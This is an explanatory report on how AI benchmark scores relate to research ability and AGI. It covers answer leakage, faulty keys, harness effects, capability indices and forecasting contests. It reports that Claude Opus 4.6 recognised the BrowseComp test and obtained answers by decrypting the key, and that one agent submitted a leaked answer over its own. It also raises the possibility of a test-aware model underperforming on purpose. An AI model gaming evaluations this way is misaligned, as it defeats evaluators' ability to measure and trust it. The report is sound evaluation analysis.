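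Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers whether Anthropic's public models show a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, rather than a lasting acceleration. The difference matters because a single jump need not lead to faster progress afterward. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump, since including them raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The public therefore has to rely on the scores of models that have not been released to tell which is happening.

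The exact factor also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, under which a doubling of progress due to AI is a warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while figures in the private version of the same document implied a factor of 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

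In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Models improve through both larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. New methods require both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute unchanged, labour must rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

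The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If labour has an exponent of 0.75 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires only about 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but self-reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and calibrated answers were hard to get.

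Answers to a hypothetical survey question at OpenAI suggest a smaller effect. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This answer is also a self-report and comes from a different company, so the gap between 1.7 and 12 mainly shows that such surveys can settle little about the size of the effect.

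### Tests of research judgment

Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth pursuing and which arguments are sound. OpenAI says that people at the company still set its research priorities and that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning.

In one METR task, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), models designed new tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

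METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. None of the designs was useful to the staff, so the bar is presumably set below usefulness. These ratings are also matters of opinion, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests only how well a model chooses between research ideas. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experts preferred. The best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance.

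Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), she reports that two recent models scored near chance (50%) and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. A score somewhat below 50% can easily be bad luck, but one well below it would suggest that the model detected real differences between the proposals and tended to prefer the ones the experts didn't.

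*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who don't always agree and may sometimes be wrong about which project would work. Funding both proposals in each pair and comparing the results would be a better test, but it could take years. Until someone does this, *TASTE* supports only the narrower conclusion that models do not share the preferences of experienced safety researchers.

### From checkable to uncheckable work

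Training plausibly explains the contrast between the proofs and the judgment tests. A program can check a proof or run code within minutes, so a model can practise on millions of examples through reinforcement learning. Nobody can tell as quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI capabilities on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. METR's estimate for Anthropic likewise covers well-specified tasks.

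Checkability only partly explains where agents succeed. Developers can test inference code by running it, yet agents at OpenAI completed only 25% of inference coding tasks unaided. Real code has to fit into a large existing system, and colleagues may never have written down much of what they know about that system.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam estimated the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimate from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam extrapolated the benchmark lengths from an index of scores, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

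Weak judgment could limit how much agents speed up research as a whole. If deciding what to try takes 20% of a researcher's time, and agents do everything else instantly, the researcher gets at most five times as much done. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold increase would require decisions to take no more than 10% of the time, or agents to speed up the decisions too.

An agent that chooses research ideas poorly can partly make up for it by testing more of them. Suppose 5% of ideas in a field work, and an experienced researcher can pick ideas that work 20% of the time but can test only one a month. The researcher averages 0.2 successes a month. An agent that picks at random but tests eight ideas a month averages 0.4. If computing costs limit the agent to two tests a month, it averages only 0.1, half the researcher's rate.

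By the same calculation, success may carry over to some kinds of research much sooner than to others. An AI company can try a change to its training methods on a small model and measure the result within days, so it can test many bad ideas without losing much time. A proposal for keeping much more capable systems safe, like some of those a model might have to judge in *TASTE*, may have no decisive test until such systems exist. Without such a test, someone has to choose among the proposals on their merits, and the *TASTE* results give little reason to trust current models with that choice.

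## What makes a score misleading

A score can mismeasure what an agent can do even when evaluators report it honestly. The agent may have found the answers online, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the harness may have suited one system better than another. Some of these errors raise scores and others lower them, and they range from a fraction of a point to more than 30 points.

### Answers found during the test

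A model can learn a test's answers from its training data, and a research agent can also come across them while it searches. Answers to the GAIA test had leaked online, so OpenAI blocked several websites before testing its deep research agent.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often agents find a test's answers online while taking it. They gave three of Perplexity's agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam and checked every page the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions, an agent found a copy of the exam on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The exam's creators restrict access to the official copy, but other users had uploaded copies with the answers. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the leaked answer was different, and submitted the leaked one.

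A leak of a few percent of a test's answers can't change a score much. Suppose 3% of the answers leak to an agent that would otherwise solve half of the questions. If it copies every leaked answer, it gets all of that 3% and half of the other 97%, for a score of 51.5%, so the leak adds at most 1.5 points. In general, a leak can add at most the share of questions that leak, multiplied by the share of those that the agent would have got wrong.

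When researchers blocked agents from Hugging Face, where copies of some test questions had leaked, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. That lowers the score on the whole exam by at most half a point, which could still reverse the ranking of two agents with nearly equal scores. The study looked for copies only on Hugging Face, so it probably missed some leaks. However, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a page from that site.

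*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for leaked answers on any site. It tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions, with and without web search. The last column below applies the formula above, assuming the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

| Test | Score without search | Score with search | Questions with a leaked answer | Most the leaks would add |
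|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% | 6.7 points |
| MMLU, medical questions | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% | 0.6 points |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% | 0.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% | 1.7 points |

Leaks could account for nearly half of the gain that searching produced on MedMCQA, an older test whose questions appear on many exam-preparation sites, but very little of the 12-point gain on MedXpertQA. The detection software missed about a sixth of the leaks in a check against human labels, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

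The paper's headline claim that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% is less convincing. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all the medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (24.8%) and its score on those for which its searches turned up no suspicious web address (20.8%). But the software detected a leaked answer for only 3 of the 149 questions, and three copied answers can add no more than 2 points. The rest of the gap could be there because the two groups of questions differed in difficulty.

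A high leakage rate doesn't always mean an inflated score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened web pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaked answers could have added little to its score.

It can also be hard to say what counts as a leak. An agent that finds a list of GAIA's answers has bypassed the task, whereas one that finds the clinical trial record behind a GAIA question has done what the question asked. Questions based on a published article fall between these cases. Finding the article makes the question much easier, but a human researcher would look for it too.

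### Models that recognise a test

The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking the BrowseComp test and obtained answers in a way the test's designers had not intended.

Anthropic later improved its checks and flagged 11 answers from the multi-agent version of the system as unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still got 8 right, so the score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

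The incident matters more for future tests than for this score. Blocking known copies of the answers works less well against a model that searches for them. A model that recognises a test could also do worse on purpose, and rerunning its correct answers would not reveal that.

### Faulty questions

If an answer key is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point. Tests that accept only questions current models get wrong are especially prone to this, because they can accept a question with a wrong key even when the models answered it correctly.

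Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys, and the models correctly answer 70% of the other 950. Screening out the questions where the models' answers match the key leaves 285 sound questions but keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 15%.

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of screening. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), the nonprofit research lab FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it would be solid at room temperature.

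Phan and colleagues, who created the exam, had experts review its biology, chemistry and health questions, and the experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two estimates differ partly because specialists can disagree about whether an answer is wrong or only debatable. Chemistry and biology make up a little under a fifth of the exam, so either estimate implies that faulty answers in these subjects would lower a perfect system's score by about 3 to 5 points. This hardly mattered when the best score was 27%, but it will matter more as scores approach 100%.

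Errors in a test's answer key also limit how high a system can score without having seen the key. If 10% of the listed answers are wrong, a system that always answers correctly should score about 90%. A score of 97% would suggest that the system had seen the key.

Reviews can also find tasks that work as written but test the wrong skill. OSWorld is meant to test how well an agent can use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Epoch AI's review, *What does OSWorld tell us about AI's ability to use computers?* (2025), found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. It also found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, without using the graphical interface. Correcting the answer key would not fix those tasks, because they measure a different ability from the intended one.

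### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can change a score, though it doesn't involve web search. The test consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

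The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from earlier moves. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness uses OpenAI's own settings, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower because of the official test harness. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

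ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
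| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Raising reasoning effort above the low setting helped a great deal in the standard harness but hardly at all in the provider's. This fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that has to rebuild its understanding at every move benefits more from thinking longer about each move.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that every model should face the same minimal conditions and that a future AGI should be able to cope with them. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with settings that preserve it, so testing them without it means testing a system nobody would use.

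François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts part of OpenAI's argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says general settings that any customer can use are fair if the company reports them and the cost, but he rules out harnesses built for the test. The Decoder reports a result that supports excluding them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the skill came from the harness.

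The 99.9% figure better describes what GPT-6 Astra can do in use, because the settings contain no knowledge of the games and the human players who set the baseline could also remember why they made their earlier moves. But 62.7% is the right figure for comparisons with models that ARC Prize tested only in the standard harness. OpenAI's launch page put 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

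GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings can't be fairly compared with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% either. Sol's score comes from the public games, which ARC Prize says are harder than the ones it used to test Astra.

The harness can even change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-6.2 has 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 has 97.7%, presumably with their providers' harnesses. The standard harness has the advantage of still separating the best models, while the provider scores are all close to the maximum.

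### Unequal budgets and selective reporting

ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost nearly five times the limit. If other models had to stop at the cap, some of them might have scored higher with GPT-6 Astra's budget.

Limits on how many steps a model can take can also distort comparisons. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model scored 39.0% on a test of exploiting recent software flaws, compared with 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, the older model kept reaching the test's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The limit made the improvement look larger, since Astra's score is about seven times 5.5% but only 3.4 times 11.5%.

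Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI's launch page reports the highest score at any effort level, which favours lucky runs. If a model has the same true ability at six effort levels, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, the best of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. On ARC-AGI-3, the 99.9% came from the high setting, and the average across all six settings was 98.3%. The choice made little difference there, but 2.5 points would be more than the gap between the leading models on BrowseComp.

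TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI offers a more innocent explanation, that models, harnesses and grading often change in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, which is hard to explain if OpenAI was only trying to improve its own position. Readers could judge such cases more easily if companies chose the test settings in advance and explained each correction.

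### Scores that are too low

Safety filters lower scores when they block tasks that the underlying model could do, as happens on GDPx. If a filter blocks 15% of a test's tasks, and the model would solve 20% of both the blocked and the unblocked tasks, its score falls from 20% to 17%.

Evaluators handle refusals in different ways. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. On a healthcare test, it let Claude Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused, so the score is for the two models combined. For another test, it used results from Claude Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards.

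Whether to test a model with its filters on depends on what the score is for. A laboratory deciding whether to buy access needs to know how often the filtered product will help. Someone judging how close AI is to AGI needs the score without filters, because refusals reflect the company's policy more than the model's ability.

Weak harnesses cause a similar error by making models look less able to learn an unfamiliar game than they are. In early 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.5 later scored 0.4%. OpenAI's experiment suggests that these scores were low partly because of the harness. The model also mattered, since GPT-6 Astra did far better even in the standard harness. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in August NVIDIA's own agent system completed all 183 levels of the public games. According to TNW, the system used Claude Opus 5, which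 had scored 30.2% in ARC Prize's tests.

If the answers haven't leaked, a high score is stronger evidence of ability than a low score is of inability. An agent can fail because of a filter, a short time limit or a poor memory system, but it is unlikely to complete 183 levels of unfamiliar games by chance. A low score is more convincing if it stays low across several good harnesses and with larger budgets.

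### Private questions, fixed collections and reported costs

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against leaks. ARC Prize tests leading models on games it doesn't publish and requires the companies running those models not to retain the games. It still sends the games to the companies' servers, so it calls this set "semi-private" and releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also leaves web search off, because a model's searches could reveal the games.

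Private questions can show whether a public score is inflated. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, says the exam has a private set for this purpose. If an agent scored 65% on the public questions and 55% on equally difficult private ones, it would probably have seen some of the public answers. With 400 private questions, chance could move the private score up or down by about 5 points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points would be weak evidence of this.

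Keeping test questions private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. FutureHouse could audit Humanity's Last Exam because most of its questions are public. A test's creators can reduce this problem by giving independent specialists confidential access, or by publishing old questions when they replace them.

A fixed document collection, such as the one BrowseComp-Plus uses, also keeps agents away from leaked answer keys. But it can't remove answers that a model learned in training, and the collection itself may contain the answers. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' study, an agent from the company Valyu found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, possibly because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on a test whose questions came from PubMed papers, its leakage rate was 78%.

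Reporting costs reveals unequal budgets. ARC Prize calculates costs from public prices, so companies' internal discounts don't affect the comparison. The company Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra on its index of many tests at about 15% of the cost per task (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Scores alone would show no progress between the two models, although a user could now run six attempts for what one used to cost.

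### Questions about the future

In forecasting contests, people and AI systems give probabilities for future events, so an agent can't look up the answers. The organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. These contests also test how well forecasters weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, which GAIA and BrowseComp mostly leave out.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of AI systems (bots) with a team of professional forecasters in a project called FutureEval. For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is

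100 × ln(*p* / *b*),

where *p* and *b* are the probabilities that the professionals and the bots gave to what actually happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the professionals give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 70%. If it happens, the professionals gain 100 × ln(0.8 / 0.7), or about 13 points. If it doesn't, they had given the outcome 20% and the bots 30%, so the professionals lose about 41 points.

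This rule rewards honest probabilities. If a forecaster believed an event had a 70% chance but said 90% to look more decisive, they would gain 25 points if the event happened and lose 110 if it didn't, for an average loss of about 15 points.

Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was similarly small in the spring, but it was 20 points a year before that. A 20-point lead is like giving the actual outcome a 61% chance every time the other team gives it 50%. A 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1% instead.

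This is strong evidence of progress because neither leaked nor memorised answers can explain it. But it doesn't show that bots reason as professionals do, since both can read betting odds and other people's published forecasts. A bot could do well by finding good forecasts and averaging them sensibly, with little analysis of its own. A contest could test for this by including questions on which nobody has published a forecast.

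Forecasting tests are also slow and noisy. If the difference between the teams typically varies by 40 points from question to question, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. That is enough precision to detect the earlier 20-point gap, but not to tell whether a lead of 0.26 points is real. Questions that resolve within a few months also can't measure how well an agent would judge a research programme whose results take ten years.

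## Combining many scores into one measure of general ability

If a research agent's score is accurate and reflects real skill at research, the third step in the argument from the score to AGI is that this skill reflects general ability. That depends on how closely skill at research correlates with skill at other kinds of work. Evaluators study this by comparing many models on many benchmarks, and some combine the results into a single number.

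### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, partly because the main ways of improving a model affect many abilities at once. A larger model trained on more text knows more chemistry, writes better code and follows instructions more closely, and scores on almost any test depend on at least one of these abilities.

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in schoolchildren in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability explained it. Factor analysis, the method that grew out of this work, checks whether one ability is enough to explain a set of correlations. In the simplest version, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the general ability. The correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. If mathematics has a loading of 0.9, coding 0.8 and web search 0.7, then mathematics and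 coding should have a correlation of 0.72, and coding and web search 0.56. If coding and web search instead had a correlation of 0.85, they would have something else in common, such as practice with tools, and the analysis would need a second factor.

A good fit doesn't prove that the general ability exists. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise without one. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Two tests then share about 36 skills on average, which gives their scores a correlation of about 0.6. A real general ability should also help with work that nobody has tested, but a collection of small skills helps only if the work uses them.

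The choice of models also affects the correlations. Among children aged 5 to 15, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds they are barely related. Models from 2023 to 2026 resemble the mixed-age group. Later models are better at almost everything, so the correlations are high, but this doesn't mean that the current model that is best at research is also the best at programming.

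### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that each model has one general ability and estimates it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach, which resembles a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI, one version of the index used 41 benchmarks.

Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

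1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = *α* × (*C* − *D*).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's Elo rating and difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle.

In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, an early set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, x on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4), or 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, x is 0.37 and the expected score is 59%. The last two rows below show the results of the same formula for stronger models.

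| Capability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

The steeper benchmark better separates models near its own difficulty, but it hardly distinguishes the two strongest. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

Epoch AI estimates each model's capability, and each test's difficulty and slope, by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. Models scored on both an old test and a new one link the two, so the index can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they have no test in common. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better.

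A single capability number can't match all of a model's scores when the model is uneven across tests. Suppose a model scores 80% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI. The first score implies a capability of about 163, and the second about 147. A simple least-squares fit to both gives about 149, which corresponds to expected scores of 58% on WeirdML and 70% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's method is more sophisticated and uses more tests, but it also gives each model one number, which here would wrongly imply that the model is better at ARC-AGI than at WeirdML.

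The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. No point on the scale marks human ability or AGI, so the index can show that models are improving but not how far they are from either. The rate of progress gives some sense of how large a difference in scores is. Epoch AI reports that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

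### Uneven models

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. This two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. It may be smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the 90% interval for an earlier model, o3, ran from 145.3 to 148.5.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The main ECI can't represent this reversal because its formula gives a more capable model a higher expected score on every benchmark. Astra has the higher main ECI, at 166, so it should also do better at software. A company that chose a coding model by its main ECI would pick Astra, despite its lower software score.

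Comparing models with people causes a bigger problem. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single number can fit both results, because it would imply that people should either beat such a model on both tests or lose to it on both.

A simpler kind of index averages the scores directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes one that combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category worth 25%. The weights strongly affect the result. On a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from its predecessor's 92% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Avoiding hallucinations counts for 5% of the current index, so a 41-point improvement would add about 2 points, whereas with a weight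 of 15% it would add about 6.

The ECI has no hand-set weights, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. If Epoch AI added ten mathematics tests, GPT-6 Astra's lead would probably grow, while adding ten software tests might put Fable 5.1 ahead. Tests of research agents may also count for little in a general index. For example, the nine tests that Artificial Analysis uses include neither GAIA nor BrowseComp.

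### Training on the same kinds of task

Scores might also rise together because every leading developer trains its models on the same kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and web search. Suppose mathematics and web search depend on separate abilities, but some developers spend far more than others on training for both. If this spending explains 80% of the variation in each score, and the rest is unrelated, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.8. A factor analysis would then find a strong common factor that reflects the size of the training budget.

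Whether benchmark scores reflect a general ability or targeted training matters for AGI because targeted training improves only the skills it targets. If a general ability drives the scores, progress on benchmarks should carry over to work that developers have never trained for. Otherwise, performance on that work could lag far behind.

One reply is that models have also improved on questions that didn't exist during their training. AI forecasters, for instance, have nearly caught up with professionals at predicting future events. The models can't have memorised the answers, but developers can still train them to forecast using past events. A test of a kind of work that no developer has thought to train models on would be more convincing.

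Another reply is that the cause of broad ability doesn't matter as long as the ability is broad. People also learn most of their skills through schooling and practice, and a doctor's knowledge is still real even though it was taught in medical school. This argument is reasonable for skills a model has already learned, but less helpful for skills it hasn't, because a person can learn a new job within months without a company designing thousands of exercises for it.

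There is also evidence that some abilities don't improve with the rest. Newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between research proposals in the *TASTE* test, although they were stronger on most benchmarks. This is only one small test, but if a general ability improved performance on everything, the newer models should have done at least a little better.

### DR Tulu 2

Training a model for one kind of work can raise its score without a matching rise in general ability. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do research. The model has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

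The researchers generated the training tasks automatically. An agent explored a collection of documents, wrote questions about what it found, and prepared a way to check the answers. The software also saved web pages that an agent working on those questions would probably look for. The model could then practise with a local search engine, which cut search costs in one comparison from $4,548 to $17.52. The model trained on general web searches, scientific literature and company filings, using only reinforcement learning and no examples from a stronger model.

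The finished agent, DR-Tulu2-4B, scored 44.6% on BrowseComp and averaged 49.3 across ten research benchmarks. The best earlier open research agent averaged 39.6. Qwen3.5-397B, a general model nearly 100 times as large, was less than a point ahead of DR-Tulu2-4B.

An index like the ECI would rate these two models almost equally capable if it used only those ten benchmarks, but they are very unlikely to be equally capable in general. A model with a hundredth of the parameters can store far less knowledge, and searching makes up for this only on tasks where the model can look things up. A high research score is therefore weaker evidence of general ability when the system was specially trained for research. This also weakens the third step for commercial research agents, because OpenAI and other developers train theirs specifically for browsing.

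The experiment also suggests that the agent learned some general research habits in addition to facts about its training topics. As Chen and colleagues added training in science and finance, the agent also improved on benchmarks outside the training subjects. Practising with a weaker search engine raised its accuracy on the live web and made it search more persistently, which is useful for research on any subject.

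But all ten benchmarks involve research. The results show skills carrying over from one research subject to another, which supports the second step of the argument, from a score to research skill. To test the third step, someone could give the model tasks unrelated to research, such as planning a school timetable or finding an error in a building plan, both before and after its research training. If it improved on those too, training for research would have improved something more general.

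### Validity and ability profiles

A combined index also inherits the weaknesses of the tests it combines. If the 41 benchmarks in the ECI were typical of those in the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 19 would have no evidence of construct validity, and at most four would use complete real-world tasks.

Combining many tests helps when their flaws are unrelated, because a faulty answer key in one test and confusing instructions in another are unlikely to favour the same model. Flaws that most tests share don't cancel out. Most benchmarks give the model a clear task, all the information it needs and an answer that someone can check, so an index built from them mainly measures ability on tasks of that kind. This may help explain why, as Hong found, neither of the two models at the top of the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

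In the 2025 paper *General Scales*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues propose giving each model a profile of several ability scores instead of a single number. They rate every test question on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose model A has an ability of 4.5 for knowledge and 2.5 for reasoning, and model B has 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, so a single index might rank them equally. But on a task that demands 4 for knowledge and 2 for reasoning, A will probably succeed and B will probably fail. On a task that demands 2 for knowledge and 3.5 for reasoning, B should succeed and A should fail. A profile that scores each ability separately can therefore predict how a model will do on a new task, if someone can rate the task's demands. It would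 also make it easier to see that a small research agent with strong search skills lacks the wider knowledge of a much larger model.

The ratings in a profile come from a language model, so they can contain the same kinds of error as other model judgments. Someone also has to choose the scales, and a weakness in an ability that no scale measures won't show up. To judge AGI from a profile, an evaluator has to decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Evaluators using frameworks that score human-like faculties have to make the same decision.

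### Perplexity as a yardstick

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and requires no test questions.

Suppose a model reads a passage and assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four words that actually come next. The average of −ln(*p*) over these words, called the log-perplexity or loss, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

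The argument for perplexity is based on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Pachocki believes that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence and that later methods mostly make use of it. Predicting ordinary text isn't practice for any particular benchmark, so perplexity partly avoids the objection about training on the same tasks. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

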